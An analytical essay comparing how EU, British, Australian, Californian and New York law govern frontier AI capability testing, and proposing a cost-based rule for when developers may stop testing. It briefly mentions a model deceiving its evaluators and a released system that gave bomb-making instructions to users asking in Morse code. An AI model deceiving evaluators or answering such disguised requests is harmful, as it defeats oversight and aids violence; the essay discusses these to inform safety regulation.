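Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. These duties clearly cover misuse by criminals and models offered as a hosted service, so they avoid both of the main difficulties with the British Act.

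A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to drawing out a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of missing a capability or being deceived by the model. They may have to adjust computation, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and fine-tune the model. At a minimum, their testing must match what realistic attackers could get the model to do and the conditions in which customers will use it. Signatories must usually also bring in independent evaluators.

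The code therefore turns the attacker standard that some developers had adopted voluntarily into a commitment that a regulator can check. It also sets a higher standard than British good practice. Its glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, while ONR's inspectors should not normally consider even best practice.

Neither Article 55 nor the code's elicitation terms allow a developer to stop because a test costs too much. If a new elicitation method cost £2 million and led to safeguards that prevented £100,000 of expected harm (invented figures), British law would not require it, even with a disproportion factor of 10. Under the code, a developer may have to use the method if it is part of the state of the art.

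The developer's best reply would be that the Act requires the code's measures to be proportionate to the risks. Meeting that requirement means weighing the effort against the size of the risk, which isn't quite the same as weighing the cost of one more test against its benefit. The AI Office's workshops on proportionate testing, which Mougan and colleagues drew on, suggest that the Commission had not settled the matter.

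The code is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently.

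### California and New York: the developer's own policy

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and the results.

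The Act doesn't set a minimum amount of elicitation. But a developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

This gives a developer a reason to promise little. A developer that promises a thousand attempts at each task in its framework and makes 900 has broken the law. If it promises "appropriate" elicitation and makes ten attempts, the Attorney General would have to show that ten was not appropriate. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which would have let a court judge the testing itself.

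New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law, and the legislature enacted those changes in 2026. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force. It also relies on the developer's published framework, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

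### How the duties compare

| Law | Who owes the duty | What must be tested | What limits the effort | May cost be weighed? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 3 | Employers | Nothing specified, but testing may be a precaution | Reasonable practicability | Yes, if grossly disproportionate | Prosecution: a real risk. Employer: it could not reasonably have done more |
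| Britain, section 6 | Those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work | Safety when people at work use the article | What is "necessary" | Indirectly | Probably the prosecution: the test was necessary |
| Australia, sections 22 to 25 | Those who design, make, import or supply plant | Safety at a workplace | What is necessary | Indirectly | Prosecution: the whole breach |
| New South Wales (main duties not in force in July 2026) | Businesses that use digital work systems | No capability testing | Reasonable practicability | Yes, if grossly disproportionate | Prosecution: the whole breach |
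| EU, Article 55 and the code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | State of the art; under the code, also what realistic attackers could do | Not expressly, but measures must be proportionate to the risk | Commission: an intentional or negligent breach. Non-signatory: its own methods are adequate |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, as the developer's framework describes | The developer's framework | If the framework allows it | Attorney General: a breach of the Act or the framework |
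| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | The developer's framework | If the framework allows it | The state: a breach |

The British and Australian Acts are therefore the only laws discussed here that limit duties to what is reasonably practicable, and their testing provisions apply that limit to making the product safe rather than to the testing itself. The EU's standard is the state of the art, while California and New York leave the amount of testing to the developer's own policy. Only the EU's standard is both in force and clearly binding on how developers test their most advanced models, and it does not specify when they may stop.

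## Could gross disproportion tell a developer when to stop testing?

None of these laws specifies when a developer has tested enough. The gross disproportion test could provide a standard, but someone would first have to adapt it from precautions to capability tests.

### The procedure

At its strongest, the proposal is a procedure that a developer would follow before it releases a model:

1. Meet good practice, by using the elicitation techniques that careful developers and evaluators already use.
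2. List further steps that could reveal more, such as a better scaffold, more attempts or more fine-tuning, alone and in combination.
3. For each step, estimate the chance that it would reveal a dangerous capability, and name the decision that this would change.
4. Estimate the sacrifice, including staff, computation and delay.
5. Take the step unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the harm that the changed decision would prevent.
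6. Stop when no remaining step passes that test, and record the reasons before release.
7. Reopen the question when methods, costs or uses change.

No court or regulator appears to have adopted this procedure for AI. Its outline follows HSE's approach to novel or complex cases in Britain, which starts from good practice and adds formal techniques such as cost-benefit analysis. But steps 3 and 5 combine the legal test with the value of information, and that combination is an inference rather than settled law.

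The closest published precedent is *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), which studied an AI model that uses X-rays to look for flaws in welds. Three of the five authors gave HSE as an affiliation. The study tested the model on 246 X-rays and compared paying an inspector £350 to check each one, relying on the model alone, and sending an inspector only the X-rays that the model flagged as showing a serious flaw.

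They then calculated what it would be worth to know the model's reliability exactly. For a project with 100 X-rays that showed one serious type of flaw, it was worth £5,107, so a company could decline a higher quote for further testing. For sound welds, further testing was worth nothing, because they did not expect better knowledge of the model's reliability to change the best way of working.

Di Francesco and colleagues treat the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. This amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, and British regulators would normally ask for a higher one. Welds are also an easier case than dangerous capabilities, because the researchers had X-rays with known answers to test against.

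Step 1 does not have to be demanding for a weak model. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accepts a method below the state of the art if that method can conclusively rule out a risk. In step 3, the developer should also decide in advance which result would lead it to add safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing a test, so that nobody argues about them after seeing the results.

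Step 7 matters because tests get cheaper and people think of new ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that once a tool outperforms people and is worth its cost, a "reasonably practicable" duty requires people to use it. Similarly, a test that was too expensive in March could become compulsory in September. Other tests are already cheap, but nobody has thought of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release.

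### A month of fine-tuning tests

Suppose a developer has followed good practice. It has given its model good tools and hundreds of attempts to break into a practice network, and every attempt has failed. The developer plans to release the model without special safeguards. Its engineers propose another month of tests, in which they would fine-tune the model on examples of successful break-ins.

As in the earlier example, an unguarded dangerous model would cause £2,000 million of harm, and safeguards would cost £40 million and remove 90% of that harm. The developer now thinks that the model has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, and that the month of testing would expose 70% of dangerous models. All these figures are invented.

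Let *S* be the sacrifice, *k* the disproportion factor, *p* the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the chance that the tests would expose a dangerous model, *r* the share of harm that safeguards would remove and *H* the harm. The developer must run the tests if

*S* ≤ *k* × *p* × *d* × *r* × *H*.

With a factor of 1, the right-hand side is £7.56 million. With a factor of 3, it is about £22.7 million.

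The tests cost £4 million. They would also delay £30 million of profit, and the developer expects to lose a third of that permanently to rivals. With small allowances for interest and for safeguards it might have to install, the sacrifice is about £14.3 million, and the developer must still run the tests.

The developer may be able to run the tests more cheaply by releasing the model on time with the safeguards in place, testing it meanwhile, and removing the safeguards if the tests find nothing. If the safeguards cost the same every month for two years, one month costs about £1.7 million, and the whole plan costs just under £6 million. The developer would then have to run the tests even with a disproportion factor of 1. This plan works only if the safeguards are ready and the developer keeps control of the model, so it would not work for a model with published weights.

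If the first month of testing finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.18%. Suppose a second month of testing would also cost £4 million but catch only 30% of the dangerous models that the first month missed. It would prevent about £1 million of expected harm, or £2.9 million after tripling. This is less than the £4 million cost, so the developer may stop, even if the second month would cause no delay.

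If the developer intended to keep the safeguards anyway, it would have to run the first month of tests only if they might show that it needed even stricter measures.

### Can anyone estimate the risk well enough?

The 0.6% is a judgement, and whether the developer must test depends heavily on it. If the tests cost £4 million and cause no delay, the developer must run them when the chance is between about 0.11% and 0.74%. Below that range the tests cost too much, and above it the developer must install safeguards whether or not it tests. Two competent experts could easily disagree by more than the width of that range.

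*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists ALARP and cost-benefit analysis among the established methods for deciding which risks to accept. But it describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because the method is hard to apply to harms that can't be quantified. One alternative it describes is to test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them. Planners use this method for climate risks, but it is largely untested for AI. Koessler and colleagues would let limits on estimated risk inform a developer's decision but not determine it.

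Other critics want more numbers because the uncertainty is so great. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' safety policies dated between 2023 and early 2025. They found that none included a process for putting probabilities on risks or accounted properly for tests that miss a danger. They want developers to publish their estimates of the total risk, of how often tests miss dangers and of how well safeguards work, even if some of these are guesses. The procedure needs almost exactly these figures. The criticism is partly out of date, since OpenAI now says it treats test results as a lower bound and adds a safety margin, but that doesn't provide an estimate of how often tests miss dangers.

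The best reply to the objection is that the burden of proof is on the developer to justify stopping. If reasonable estimates of the chance run from 0.05% to 2%, the developer must either install safeguards or find a test good enough to settle the matter. This is an inference from British law, but it resembles the precautionary approach of HSE's major-hazards inspectors.

### Would a small chance of catastrophe make testing endless?

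Collman and colleagues point out that a failed bridge can kill only a limited number of people, but they think the worst outcome of AI research is the extinction of all life on Earth. If they are right, even a tiny chance of finding a danger might seem to justify another test, however many the developer had already run.

The size of the catastrophe does not have that effect once someone gives it a finite value. Suppose the possible harm is £1 trillion and the other figures stay the same. With a factor of 3, the developer must install the £40 million safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 in 67,500. If that chance is 0.6%, the safeguards still leave £600 million of expected harm. If withholding the model would cost £500 million in lost profit, as in an earlier example, the developer must then withhold it even with a factor of 1. It can stop testing whenever it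 likes by giving up the release.

If the developer keeps testing and finds nothing dangerous for two months, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 in 790. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could then release the model with safeguards. Many people would refuse to accept that risk, so the procedure needs an upper limit on risk, as nuclear regulation has. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits.

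A developer could not argue that cyberattacks and biological weapons fall outside HSE's limit to "reasonably foreseeable hazardous events", because developers describe both in their own policies.

### Does delay count as a sacrifice?

The developer can count as costs the £10 million of profit it will lose for good and the interest on the £20 million that will arrive a month late, by analogy with HSE's treatment of deferred oil production.

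If the developer claimed that a month's delay would lose the whole £30 million, the sacrifice would be about £34 million and it could skip the tests. The decision would then depend on a sales forecast by the company that wants to skip them. A regulator should ask for evidence, such as what happened to sales after earlier delays. Even if the forecast were right, the sacrifice would be only about 4.5 times the benefit, which is too close to the factor of 3 for HSE to find the case compelling when the inputs are so uncertain.

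Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients whose doctors would have used it, but a company can't count other people's losses. Fingleton would relax that rule for nuclear companies. He calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Regulators can't consider this benefit in individual decisions, but he thinks the government should consider it when deciding how much risk is tolerable.

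The same division of work would suit AI. A government could weigh the public benefits of advanced models once, when it set the disproportion factor or the upper limit on risk. If each developer could cite the benefits of its own product, the calculation would favour whoever made the most optimistic forecast. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against assuming that developers can predict benefits accurately while their lawyers argue that harm is impossible to predict. A developer that counts uncertain benefits should also have to count harms that are just as uncertain.

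A developer might also argue that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. If half the harm would happen anyway, the tests would prevent only £3.78 million of harm. Three times that is £11.3 million, which is less than the £14.3 million sacrifice, so the developer could stop. But every developer could make the same argument about its rivals. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when companies measure only the risk they add to a shifting baseline, such as competitors' models, total risk can rise unnoticed. The argument should succeed only if the rival's model is already available, equally capable and unguarded.

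### Could a developer gain by not looking?

The developer makes the estimate that decides whether it must test. If it reports a 0.1% chance of danger instead of 0.6%, it can skip the £4 million tests even if they would cause no delay. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects more broadly that developers' safety policies let the developer select the risks, set the thresholds and judge its own safeguards sufficient, although society should decide which risks are tolerable. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would show an unacceptable risk, which would give companies a strong reason not to make one.

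The burden of proof is of limited help. The National Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it lacked evidence, but it was in court only because a man had died. If nobody has suffered harm, a prosecutor must first show a real risk, and there may be little evidence of one if the developer never looked for it. Constructive knowledge, as in *Allison*, also helps only if someone brings a case.

A law could reduce this advantage by requiring safeguards on untested models or by having someone independent choose the starting probability. Regulators would also have to check developers' claims about attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether elicitation matches the effort that likely attackers would make, but a company can promise this without offering any evidence that it does so.

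The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law based on strict liability, under which developers would pay for catastrophic harm they cause, however careful they were. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody can trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. Under such a law, a developer would gain much less from ignorance, because it would have to pay whether or not it had known of the danger. But a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, so the developer would still have too little reason to test.

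### Can anyone check the computation?

Much of the record is easy to check. A regulator can read the list of options, compare the claimed costs with the company's accounts, and have an independent tester repeat the tests on a saved copy of the model.

The 0.6% is much harder to check. If such estimates are accurate, about 1 in 167 similar models will prove dangerous, so a developer that releases four models a year would expect to wait more than 40 years for the first. A regulator could instead use predictions that are easier to check. Before the month began, the developer could predict how many steps of a practice break-in the fine-tuned model would complete. If its models kept doing better than it predicted, the regulator would have good reason to distrust its 0.6%. This suggestion is also an inference from how forecasting works, and no regulator appears to use such a check for AI.

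Whoever does the checking needs independence and access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which developers chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope of its work and could sometimes block publication of bad results. One proposed remedy is for a regulator to keep a list of assessors and rotate them. Assessors also need more than the model's answers to ordinary prompts, since studies suggest that tests limited to outputs miss risks. In the example, the assessor would need permission to fine-tune the model.

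A developer could still fill in the record after deciding to release. Feakins and colleagues discuss this problem as "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision already made. Dating each estimate before the tests begin would make this harder, though not impossible.

Even an imperfect record would be better than unexplained decisions. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that in June 2026 the US government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. In August, ARI (2026) complained that the government was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer cannot plan its tests around criteria it has not seen. With a written computation, the developer and the regulator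 could at least argue about the same figures.

### Four other stopping rules

A developer could choose a simpler rule for the month of fine-tuning tests. Suppose its model completes 9 of the 32 steps of a practice break-in, would be dangerous at 20, and no longer does better when given more tokens.

With a fixed effort budget, the developer decides in advance how much to spend on elicitation. If training cost £1,000 million and the budget is 1% of that, the developer has £10 million. If it has already spent £9 million, it can't pay for the month and stops. This rule is the easiest to check and the hardest to manipulate, but the developer would stop at the same point even if the model had reached step 19.

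A developer that stops testing when gains flatten would also skip the month of fine-tuning, because extra tokens no longer help. But that plateau is poor evidence about what fine-tuning would add. If the developer applied the rule to each technique separately, it would have to start fine-tuning to find out whether the gains flatten.

A developer that uses a safety margin assumes that others will get more out of the model than it did. If it allows for 8 more steps, it treats the model as reaching 17 and may stop testing. If it allows for 12, it treats the model as reaching 21 and must test further or install safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes margins that developers set as a number of months or as an amount of "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. The EU code requires a margin that covers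 weak elicitation, among other uncertainties, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' policies often leave such margins out. With a margin, the developer does not have to estimate a probability, but somebody has to decide how large the margin should be. The month of tests would help with that decision by showing how much fine-tuning adds.

Finally, the developer could assume that the model is dangerous, install the safeguards and release it on time. The best reason for this rule is that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains. But in this example the safeguards cost 3.7 times as much as the harm they would prevent, so under a factor of 3 the developer would not have to install them.

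| Rule | Run the month of tests? | Expected cost (£ million) | Expected harm left (£ million) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed budget | No | 0 | 12 |
| Stop when gains flatten | No | 0 | 12 |
| Safety margin of 8 steps | No | 0 | 12 |
| Safety margin of 12 steps | Yes, or install safeguards | 14.3 or 40 | 4.4 or 1.2 |
| Assume the capability | No | 40 | 1.2 |
| Gross disproportion, with a delayed release | Yes | 14.3 | 4.4 |
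| Gross disproportion, with temporary safeguards | Yes | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Gross disproportion works well in this example partly because the example supplies a probability. Without a credible probability, it is more reliable to use a large safety margin or assume the model is dangerous. The rules can also be combined. A margin can quickly clear a model that is far below the threshold, and a flat curve can show when to change technique. Developers then need the full calculation only for expensive tests that might change the decision.

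### Should a regulator fix a safe level?

Developers would probably prefer a legal safe harbour to any of these calculations, because a company that stays within one knows that it has complied. Fingleton considered one for nuclear plants. It would have set a "fixed level at which a risk is deemed to be ALARP", based on radiation dose.

Fingleton decided against a safe harbour. His stated reason is that the government could create suitable presumptions, and keep regulation proportionate, by giving directions to regulators. Under his Recommendation 6, regulators would treat a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". A company below that level could usually stop, but a regulator could still object if, for example, the company had ignored a very cheap precaution. Fingleton also complains that companies and inspectors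 apply the existing numerical targets too rigidly. He does not give this as a reason for rejecting a safe harbour, but a fixed level could well have made the problem worse.

The case against a fixed level is stronger for AI, because an instrument can measure a radiation dose but not the chance that a model has an undiscovered ability. A regulator could instead fix an amount of effort, such as 1,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each. Compliance would be easy to verify, but a developer could stop after the thousandth attempt even if the model had nearly succeeded.

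A presumption like Fingleton's would suit AI better. A developer that had completed an up-to-date list of tests could normally stop, unless its own results or a newly published method gave it a strong reason to continue. Suppose a two-day trial of fine-tuning raised the number of steps the developer's model completed in the practice break-in from 9 to 15. The developer would then have to run the full month of tests or install the safeguards, even though it had finished the list.
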